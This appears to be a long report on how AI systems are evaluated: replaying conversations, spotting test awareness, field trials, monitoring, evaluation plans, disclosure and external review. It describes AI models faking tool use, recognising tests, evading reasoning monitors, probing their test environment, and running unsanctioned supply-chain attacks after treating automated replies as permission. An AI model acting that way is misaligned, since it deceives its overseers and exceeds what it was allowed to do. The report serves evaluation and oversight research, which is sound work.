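The failure rate and the frequency of the requests are both uncertain. If the 5% comes from 5 failures on 100 test prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%, which gives about 2 to 11 expected failures a day. To estimate how common the requests are, the developer might read 100,000 conversations and find ten of them, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100,000.

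The comparison is most useful when the figures disagree. If the monitor reports ten failures a day, there may be twenty, because the chatbot does worse on real questions than on test prompts or because more people ask such questions than expected. The ten reports could also be false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless requests would produce ten false alarms a day, so somebody has to read what it flags. A day with no reports is weak evidence of a problem, since it would happen by chance about 8% of the time. A week with none would suggest that the monitor is broken or that one of the other figures is badly wrong.

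### Replaying real conversations

Before release, a new model has no traffic to monitor, but the developer can test it on conversations users had with the old model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They took a random sample, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of a tool, to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on real conversations with it to check the forecasts.

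The replays predicted changes in misbehaviour more reliably than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers more often than GPT-5 to the Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing (4.1% against 1.8%), but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, as the replays had suggested it would. Both results can be true, because a model may do worse on the hardest requests and better on the ordinary ones that make up most of the traffic.

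Before looking at the real data for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that replays would be more accurate than a much cruder method, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. Overall, the data did not support this (p = 0.66). The replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the categories a developer most wants to know about, but the developer does not know beforehand which ones they will be.

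The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the gap to differences between their replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

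Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal a fault nobody has listed. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. However, the team ran this search afterwards, and the evidence is limited to one fairly common fault.

Like benchmarks, replays can miss rare failures. The chatbot's mistake about medicines occurs five times in a million requests, so a replay of 100,000 requests would have a 39% chance of containing at least one case.

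The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and programmers who connect their own software to the model. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow such use of their data, and removed identifying details first. Someone planning a crime has good reason to stay out of such a sample, so the forecasts are better evidence about everyday faults than about deliberate misuse.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live versions could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model then had to pick the real session from a pair, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. It wrongly chose the imitation 11.6% of the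 time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites a section on forecasts from internal coding traffic in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model.

Evaluators who have no access to a company's data can still replay public conversations, and they don't need anyone's permission to do so. WildChat is a collection of such conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free use of ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. OpenAI warns that people who volunteer their chats may hold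 back the sensitive ones, and that the way people use AI has changed since the chats were collected.

### When a model recognises a test

Replays also look like real use, which matters because models are getting better at noticing tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

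Williams and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They showed GPT-5.2 its own earlier sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replays. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

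Tests and real use also differ in how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations. The gap from real use is therefore largest for scheming, where a false result would matter most. The 26.8% does not continue the earlier rise to 20.6%, because the models and tests were different.

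*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, although a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. The paper uses "metagaming" for a broader habit that includes reasoning about how the developer will grade or oversee the model. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% of runs on the scheming tests and 76% on the cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It also appeared in 29% of runs on SWE-Bench, an ordinary programming benchmark, so the problem extends beyond alignment tests.

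Making the questions more natural will not be enough if the environment reveals that the model is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

All the figures for spontaneous awareness depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI found that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though so far mainly when researchers told them to. Low counts may therefore miss some awareness. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

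### A test with the safeguards off

Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. It could also behave worse if it concludes that its environment is not real. This makes AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the model to carry out such attacks, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed parts of the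 local environment, Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

This version of the model went well beyond its task in roughly three out of ten runs under these conditions. The comparison with the older models is also informative, with two reservations. First, completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the older models may have tried and failed more often. However, AISI's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), also finds that Astra took unsanctioned actions of all kinds at a higher rate. Second, Astra may have been quicker to notice the simulation. AISI believes this may have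 driven some of the behaviour, but still finds the behaviour concerning and thinks the model might attempt it outside a simulation.

The 29.2% does not mean that the released product attacks somebody in three sessions out of ten. In general, the rate of harm from a product is

The rate of harm from a situation in deployment is how often the situation arises, multiplied by how often the model without safeguards does harm in it, multiplied by the share of those harmful cases that the safeguards miss.

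AISI's figure estimates the middle term. If such a situation came up in 1 in 100,000 customer sessions and the safeguards missed 1 attack in 50, the product would complete about six attacks in 100 million sessions. Both of those rates are invented, because the test did not measure them. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but somebody would have to test them against attacks that the model starts by itself, because a filter that reliably catches malicious requests from customers might do worse when the customer has asked for nothing wrong.

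The bare figure is much more accurate for some users. A company that runs the model on hacking exercises all day with the filters off constantly creates the situation and has removed one of the main safeguards. AI developers do this when they test their models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of that kind. AISI's result is therefore more direct evidence about the risk inside a laboratory than about that from the public product.

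OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This may still be consistent with AISI's result, because a model can break fewer rules overall but more in one kind of situation. OpenAI's average is more useful to a customer who uses Astra to write letters, while AISI's figure is more useful to one who gives it hard security problems.

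### Field trials and staged release

In a field trial, people interact with the system under conditions close to real use while the evaluator records everything. NIST included one in the pilot of its programme ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications for three harmless tasks. One task was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals around someone's diet and to plan a journey without inventing facts.

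To test the applications, NIST gave them fixed prompts, had red-teamers try to make them break their rules (for example, by getting a travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu), and asked ordinary users to plan a trip or a meal of their own. The users and red-teamers filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators judged 508 conversations. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk.

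| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. But the three kinds of test gave clearly different results for the same application. Someone who saw only the fixed prompts would have been reassured about B, which looked riskiest with ordinary users, and alarmed about C, which looked safest. One possible reason is that the fixed prompts for meal planning combined allergies, coeliac disease and a request for food "the more raw, the better", which few people would ask for in one conversation. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, which is cautious but hides the differences between them, the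 pilot's most useful finding.

Annotators and users also disagreed. In the field test of the travel planner, the risk score was 3.06 based on annotators' answers and 1.67 based on users' answers. For the television application, the scores were 3.58 and 5.00 respectively. The two groups answered different questions, so this is only suggestive, but a traveller may well be pleased with directions to a landmark without knowing that it does not exist. The annotators were often unsure themselves. When they first judged whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

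A larger trial could show how often an application helps or harms people, and which people. However, NIST says its field tests take place under "pseudo-real world conditions". The testers had instructions and did not have to eat any meal an application suggested. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, and a pilot with seven applications could hardly support one.

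In a staged release, the developer gives the real product to a small share of customers first. This limits the damage from common faults but is a poor way to find rare ones. If 1% of the chatbot's users get the new version, they send it 10,000 requests a day, and one of those is the dangerous question about medicines. At a 5% failure rate, it will fail on that question about once every 20 days, and a monitor that catches half the failures will report one about every 40 days. A developer that widens the release after two weeks without a report has learned almost nothing about this fault. The first customers may also be unusual. If they are all software companies, they may never ask about medicines.

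### Monitoring after release

Once a product is released to everyone, it gets enough traffic for rarer faults to appear, but the developer needs a way to notice them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's most recent work on this, which draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays reliable, how people experience it, whether it resists attacks and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has on people.

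Many of the difficulties Rao and colleagues describe would affect the chatbot. Different organisations may hold the relevant records. The company has some conversations, a pharmacy that built the chatbot into its own app may have others, and only a hospital knows that a patient fell ill. Companies share little information about incidents. Drift, a gradual change in how well the system works, is also hard to detect, and deception is harder still. Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor, how often, and how much of the work people should check by hand.

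They mainly document problems and do not offer a tested method. They describe best practice, validated methods and even shared vocabulary as still at an early stage. Outsiders therefore have no agreed standard for judging a developer's claim that it monitors its product, and a law requiring monitoring would not by itself create one. The most informative figure the developer could publish is the share of known failures that its monitor catches. Without it, a reader who sees "two reports a day" cannot tell whether there were four failures or four hundred.

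Outsiders can collect some of the other figures themselves. For example, AISI studied what people use AI agents for by examining 177,000 software tools made for agents. Such a study can help an evaluator judge which situations are common enough to test, though it cannot count failures.

### Letting real use correct the tests

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that AI testing should develop as the testing of medicines and cars did, by checking early tests against what happens later in real use. They cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

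Weidinger and colleagues use the Covid-19 vaccine as an example from medicine. Reports to an American database of side effects helped to reveal a heart inflammation that mainly affected young males, and health authorities then changed the recommended dosing for boys aged 12 to 17. Car safety efforts at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes. As deaths kept rising, attention turned to how well the car protects people in a crash, and European rules later included pedestrians and cyclists. Real accidents changed both what the tests measured and how they measured it. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues suggest, for example, that if monitoring shows that programmers often misunderstand code that a model has written correctly, evaluators should start testing whether the code is easy to read.

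Lessons about everyday faults in one model often apply to the next. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. This weakens the objection that a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has finished studying it, while a vaccine stays the same for years.

The objection is more serious for harms so severe that waiting for the first case is unacceptable. Weidinger and colleagues accept that tests before release must come first for such harms. Near misses can still improve those tests, though. AISI built its supply-chain test from cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, and it considers past incidents a valuable guide to how models behave. It also says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent, unsolved problem.

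For ordinary failures, the corrections can be simple. The chatbot's developer might read the conversations the monitor flagged and find that most contained misspelt brand names, while the controlled test had used the correct chemical names. Adding misspelt names to the test would probably raise the 5% to something closer to what patients encounter. The developer could then run the improved test on the next model before any patient uses it.

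## Documenting the evaluation plan and its results

When a developer adds misspelt brand names to a test of medical advice, it changes what a pass means. The result becomes more informative if the developer makes the change before testing the next model, but if it waits until that model has failed the old version, outsiders may suspect that it rewrote the test to get a pass. They can tell which happened only if the developer dated its documents.

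Before testing, evaluators can write an evaluation plan that states the purpose, scope, methods, parameters and decision rule. Afterwards, they can write an evaluation report that states what they did, found and concluded.

A plan makes it harder to change the pass mark once the results are in, for example by switching from the upper limit to the observed rate. It also makes it harder to drop failed tests. A reader of a report on twelve tests can't tell whether the evaluators ran fifteen, but if the plan lists fifteen, the reader can ask about the other three.

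A report lets readers notice when somebody claims more than the evaluators tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To assess it, readers need to know the evaluation's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the qualifications of the people who judged the answers. According to the paper, such claims typically come with a vague description of the method and rely on internal testers alone.

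Evaluators can move a pass mark without meaning to cheat. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that most criteria for language models are written in ordinary prose, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. The researchers therefore put the full specification of each test under version control before they collected any data. This does not prevent later changes, but it makes them visible to anyone who can read the history. Their software also stopped a run if the provider returned a different model version from the one specified.

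### What a plan should contain

The official's plan could fit on one page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow the sale of the AI system in the country for the next 12 months |
| Scope | Software developers who work at a plant, have no cybersecurity training and use the system to attack the plant's network |
| Exclusions | Outside attackers, physical access to servers, accidents, plants abroad, languages other than English, and the strength of the safeguards, which have their own test |
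| Tasks | Start from one office computer, reach a server and wipe it, on closed copies of the networks of 61 randomly selected plants with the required security products running |
| Parameters | One run per network, 50 million tokens per run, a scaffold built for hacking, safeguards off, and a check of the model version before each run |
| Scoring | A run succeeds if the system wipes the server, even through a hole that the designers left open by mistake. Two people read every successful run |
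| Decision rule | Refuse if three or more runs succeed |
| Stopping conditions | Halt everything if the system contacts anything outside the closed network. Otherwise finish all 61 runs, whatever the early ones show |
| Changes | Record the date and reason for each change, and whether anyone had already seen results |
| Owner | The ministry's head of testing, by name, who signs both the plan and the report |

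The decision rule follows from the 10% threshold. If the runs are independent, two successes in 61 give a 95% upper limit just below 10%. A plan with 29 runs would have to reject the system after a single success, so it would reject a system with a true success rate of 1% about a quarter of the time. With 61 runs, this would happen about 2% of the time.

The plan must specify in advance when testing ends, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a pass more likely. Suppose the official checks the results after 29, 46 and 61 runs and stops when the upper confidence limit first falls below 10%. A system that succeeds exactly 10% of the time would pass about 9% of the time, although the official believes the chance of such a pass is at most 5%.

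The other stopping condition protects people outside the test. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent escapes its operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. A plan can turn these practices into instructions by naming who may halt the runs and who may restart them. Otherwise, a tester who sees unexpected activity has to decide whether it justifies ruining an expensive experiment.

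### Guidance for evaluators

In the United States, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The draft has three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

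The draft would help the official write the entries on scope, tasks and parameters. But it covers automated benchmarks and focuses on capabilities, so it is less useful for red-teaming, studies with human volunteers or tests of what a model tends to do. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

In August 2026 NIST published a broader draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It presents a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. The draft covers many kinds of AI, including agents, and comments closed on 6 October.

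The international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES) built its July 2026 guidance on AI 800-2 and went into more detail about elicitation. If evaluators tune their prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES therefore tells them to divide the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that they don't look at until the final run. It also tells them to record every setting they tried, what they changed and why, and to keep complete logs, marked as debugging, development or final runs, along with the exact versions of the model and the test code.

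These records would let a reader check whether the evaluators reported their final run or one they preferred. However, the split leaves small benchmarks with few questions for the final run. With 100 questions, perhaps 25 remain, and finding no failures on 25 independent questions only rules out failure rates above about 11%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with many questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

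Besides agents and propensities, the document leaves out safeguards, human uplift, how to build new tests and how to interpret results. It also has no step at which evaluators decide what result would count as dangerous. It does call preregistration (fixing the research approach before collecting data) best practice for AI evaluations. Evaluators would even draft the report of results before preparing the model for testing. But this appears only in the glossary, so an evaluator who works through the steps in order could easily miss it.

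### Comments on the NIST draft

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society organisations told NIST that evaluators could carefully follow its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations and still miss serious harm. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had applied the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether the models steered people by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators make the most consequential decisions in the first part of the draft, where they define what to measure and why.

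The coalition wants evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means the system responds differently to otherwise identical requests because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means its outputs leave a protected group worse off. The coalition also asks for stricter standards in high-stakes fields, monitoring after release, a role for legal and compliance staff in the design, and recommended steps for evaluators who discover harm.

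Discriminatory bias was one of the largest categories in the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied, but NFHA complains that general questions about stereotypes don't reveal whether a model steers Black and white families to different neighbourhoods. Its letter gives no figures from the housing test, so readers can't judge how often the models did this. The argument doesn't depend on the rate, though, because nobody will measure steering if the plan never mentions it, however good the statistics are.

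When NFHA staff read the raw answers, they also found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. Another problem was that the provider of the AI model they used as a judge could withdraw it, which would leave them unable to repeat the evaluation. A plan that relies on an AI judge should name a replacement and explain how the evaluators will check that the two give similar scores.

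Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft but argues that it concentrates too much on accuracy. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks, its owner can keep it away from the other 30% only if it fails at the same tasks each time. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, with five runs of each task. In models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

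The researchers want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right and break it down into four questions: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with rephrased requests, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators release transcripts and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. In a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores did not reveal.

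Their case is convincing for products that people rely on, though they acknowledge that their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks. The case applies less well to misuse, because an attacker who can retry does not need a reliable assistant. NIST could reasonably require evaluators to state in the plan whether reliability matters to the decision, and to repeat runs when it does.

### A standard for reports

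McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about biological and chemical benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat;
- how the evaluators built and scored it;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
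- how the model performed;
- how people or other comparison points performed;
- how the evaluators interpreted the results.

A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report, even if it is available elsewhere, so that readers don't have to piece it together. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement instead.

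One criterion gives full credit only if the report states which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose these ranges before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A higher score would lead to further testing, but it is only weak evidence of expert skill because the test is easier than real laboratory work. Readers who see this rule in advance can object to it before the evaluators have a result to defend.

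STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could describe a useless test in full and get a perfect score, although readers could then see that it was useless.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The number of criteria that apply varies from test to test because some are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by a model.

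| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory instructions | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Its best-reported test, part of LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues took the best example of each practice from any of the reports and found that, together, the developers fully satisfied 8 of 23 criteria and partly satisfied another 8. Each developer could improve its reports by adopting the others' best practices. For example, Google gave margins of error for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts.

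None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were example questions, full elicitation details, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last was also a problem in OpenAI's argument that o3 would not meaningfully help novices.

Missing details can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, so readers could conclude that o3 was no better. On a harder version, in which the models had to identify every correct answer, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might hide progress. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed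 and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and perhaps level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they judged reports published before it existed. The scoring also requires judgement. They mostly had two people score each test separately, then discussed the differences and invited the companies to object. Their sample probably makes the industry look more open than it is, because they chose companies that already disclosed a lot.

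It is harder to say whether reports have improved since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but nobody appears to have scored the 2026 reports against STREAM. NPR found that system cards can still include little about how developers reached their results, which suggests that some of the gaps remain. A small team could quickly score each developer's latest report to show which gaps the companies had closed after learning about the standard.

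### What to publish and what to withhold

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because a report that explains exactly how evaluators got a model to help with a virus could help someone else do the same. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, suggests three levels of disclosure for biological evaluations. An asterisk in its list means that the level may depend on the result.

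| Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, models tested\*, example tasks\*, main findings\*, limitations |
| Trusted agencies, researchers and companies | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation\*, ways of enhancing the model\* |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

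The forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published for the international network, recommends the greatest possible transparency by default. Evaluators would still withhold dangerous datasets, methods of attack and questions that developers could train on. They would also declare any conflict of interest, which is not on the forum's list.

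The two approaches often lead to the same decision. Under both, evaluators would publish a study's limitations and withhold a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. The approaches differ when nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous. The forum's scheme keeps a full threat model within the trusted network, whereas the Canadian approach would require evaluators to have a specific reason to withhold it. The Canadian default is better for a report that supports a release, because the company asking for trust also decides what to hide. The forum's caution makes more sense for evaluators who have just found a serious weakness, and it would allow them to say more once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

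Security does not explain all the gaps in the 2025 reports. The forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed, yet none of the three companies' reports included one. It is less clear whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many experts told the forum that they should, but there was not enough agreement for the forum to recommend it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers who fear helping attackers or competitors should show the details to an independent body, which could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

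The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that researchers may keep most details private when a model has crossed a threshold. Both practices are sensible, but readers who know about them can take an unusually thin report as a sign that the model crossed a threshold. A developer can avoid this signal by deciding in the evaluation plan what it will publish under either result.

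Evaluators also keep questions secret so that models can't learn the answers. Scale AI and the American institute withheld the data for DualChem, their set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also opened a service that tests models on data that developers can't see. Secrecy makes the scores more reliable but stops outsiders from checking the questions. To partly make up for this, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated a hidden dataset and perhaps publish artificial examples. The official could do the same instead of publishing maps of 61 real plant networks, which would help an attacker far more than a reader.

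### Registering plans in advance

No developer appears to have published a full safety evaluation plan for a particular model before testing it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark in its Claude 4 report, but neither company stated in its report which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction about GPT-5.4, but this tested their forecasting method and did not commit the company to any decision about the model.

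Researchers outside the AI companies have shown that they can register a test for models that have not yet been released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the temptation to try several models and settings until one gives the desired result. The researchers first ran their tests on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, rules for excluding data, thresholds and criteria for which future models would qualify. They then ran the registered tests on the six qualifying models that came out afterwards. They could not have adjusted the tests to suit those six, because nobody outside the companies could use them when the tests were registered.

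A developer could do much the same between one model and the next, but it has more reason to want flexibility. A registered test may be too easy by the time the model is ready, and the developer may discover a new threat halfway through. Developers also weigh many kinds of evidence together, which is hard to reduce to a rule. Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. The developer could still change its mind after seeing the evidence, but it would have to explain why. That seems a fair compromise if the developer runs every registered test and reports the results, even after adding better ones.

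A developer can register its evaluation plan without disclosing it, so secrecy is a weak reason not to register. It publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After testing, it can show the plan to a government institute, which checks it against the code. A dishonest developer could still register ten plans with different pass marks and later show only one whose pass mark the model met. A public register that lists every plan for a given model would expose this, because the institute would see ten codes and ask for the other nine plans.

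## Reviewing a suite from outside

A public register could show that the official wrote the plan before the test. The plan could still be bad, or the official's staff could have carried it out incorrectly, so somebody else has to check the work. People use "external evaluation" for four kinds of checking, and a company that says outsiders have evaluated its model may mean any of them.

| Activity | In the official's case | What it can miss |
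|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | A second team runs the same attacks with the same settings | A flaw in the design, which the second team copies |
| Running new tests | A second team builds its own networks and chooses its own attacks | Mistakes in the official's results |
| Reviewing the argument | Experts read the plan and the report, and judge whether the results justify a sale | Mistakes that the documents don't reveal |
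| Auditing the organisation | Auditors check whether the developer sells the version that the official tested, and who can overrule its safety staff | A dangerous ability that nobody has tested for |

### Repeating tests and adding new ones

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways its member companies use third parties, without setting a standard. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can examine the model with their own methods, including trying to break its safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's staff, for example when a biologist helps write test questions. In November 2025, OpenAI listed the services it wanted from third parties and divided the work in much the same way. A biologist who helps write the questions may greatly improve a suite, but she can't also count as its reviewer because she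 helped design it.

Assessors seldom repeat a whole suite. According to the Forum, they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may find mistakes in the original code, or scores that change when somebody slightly rewords a prompt. To repeat these tests, they need a nearly identical version of the model and exact records of the prompts and scoring, which are often hard to get.

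Results close to a threshold are also the most likely to change by chance. If the AI system's true success rate is 5%, it would pass the official's rule, which allows two successes in 61 runs, about 41% of the time. If it passed and a second team repeated the test on 61 new plants, it would fail the repeat about 59% of the time, even though neither team had made a mistake. The teams can avoid a dispute by agreeing beforehand to combine their runs. Up to six successes in 122 runs would keep the 95% upper limit below 10%.

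A second team that designs its own tests won't copy the flaws in the official's design. An answer that two teams reach by different methods is more credible than one they reach by the same method. The Forum warns that few people combine knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with skill at drawing out a model's abilities, so a reassuring result from a weak team may only reflect the team's lack of knowledge or skill.

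New tests also lose value if the developer learns the questions. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. The argument had two premises:

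1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

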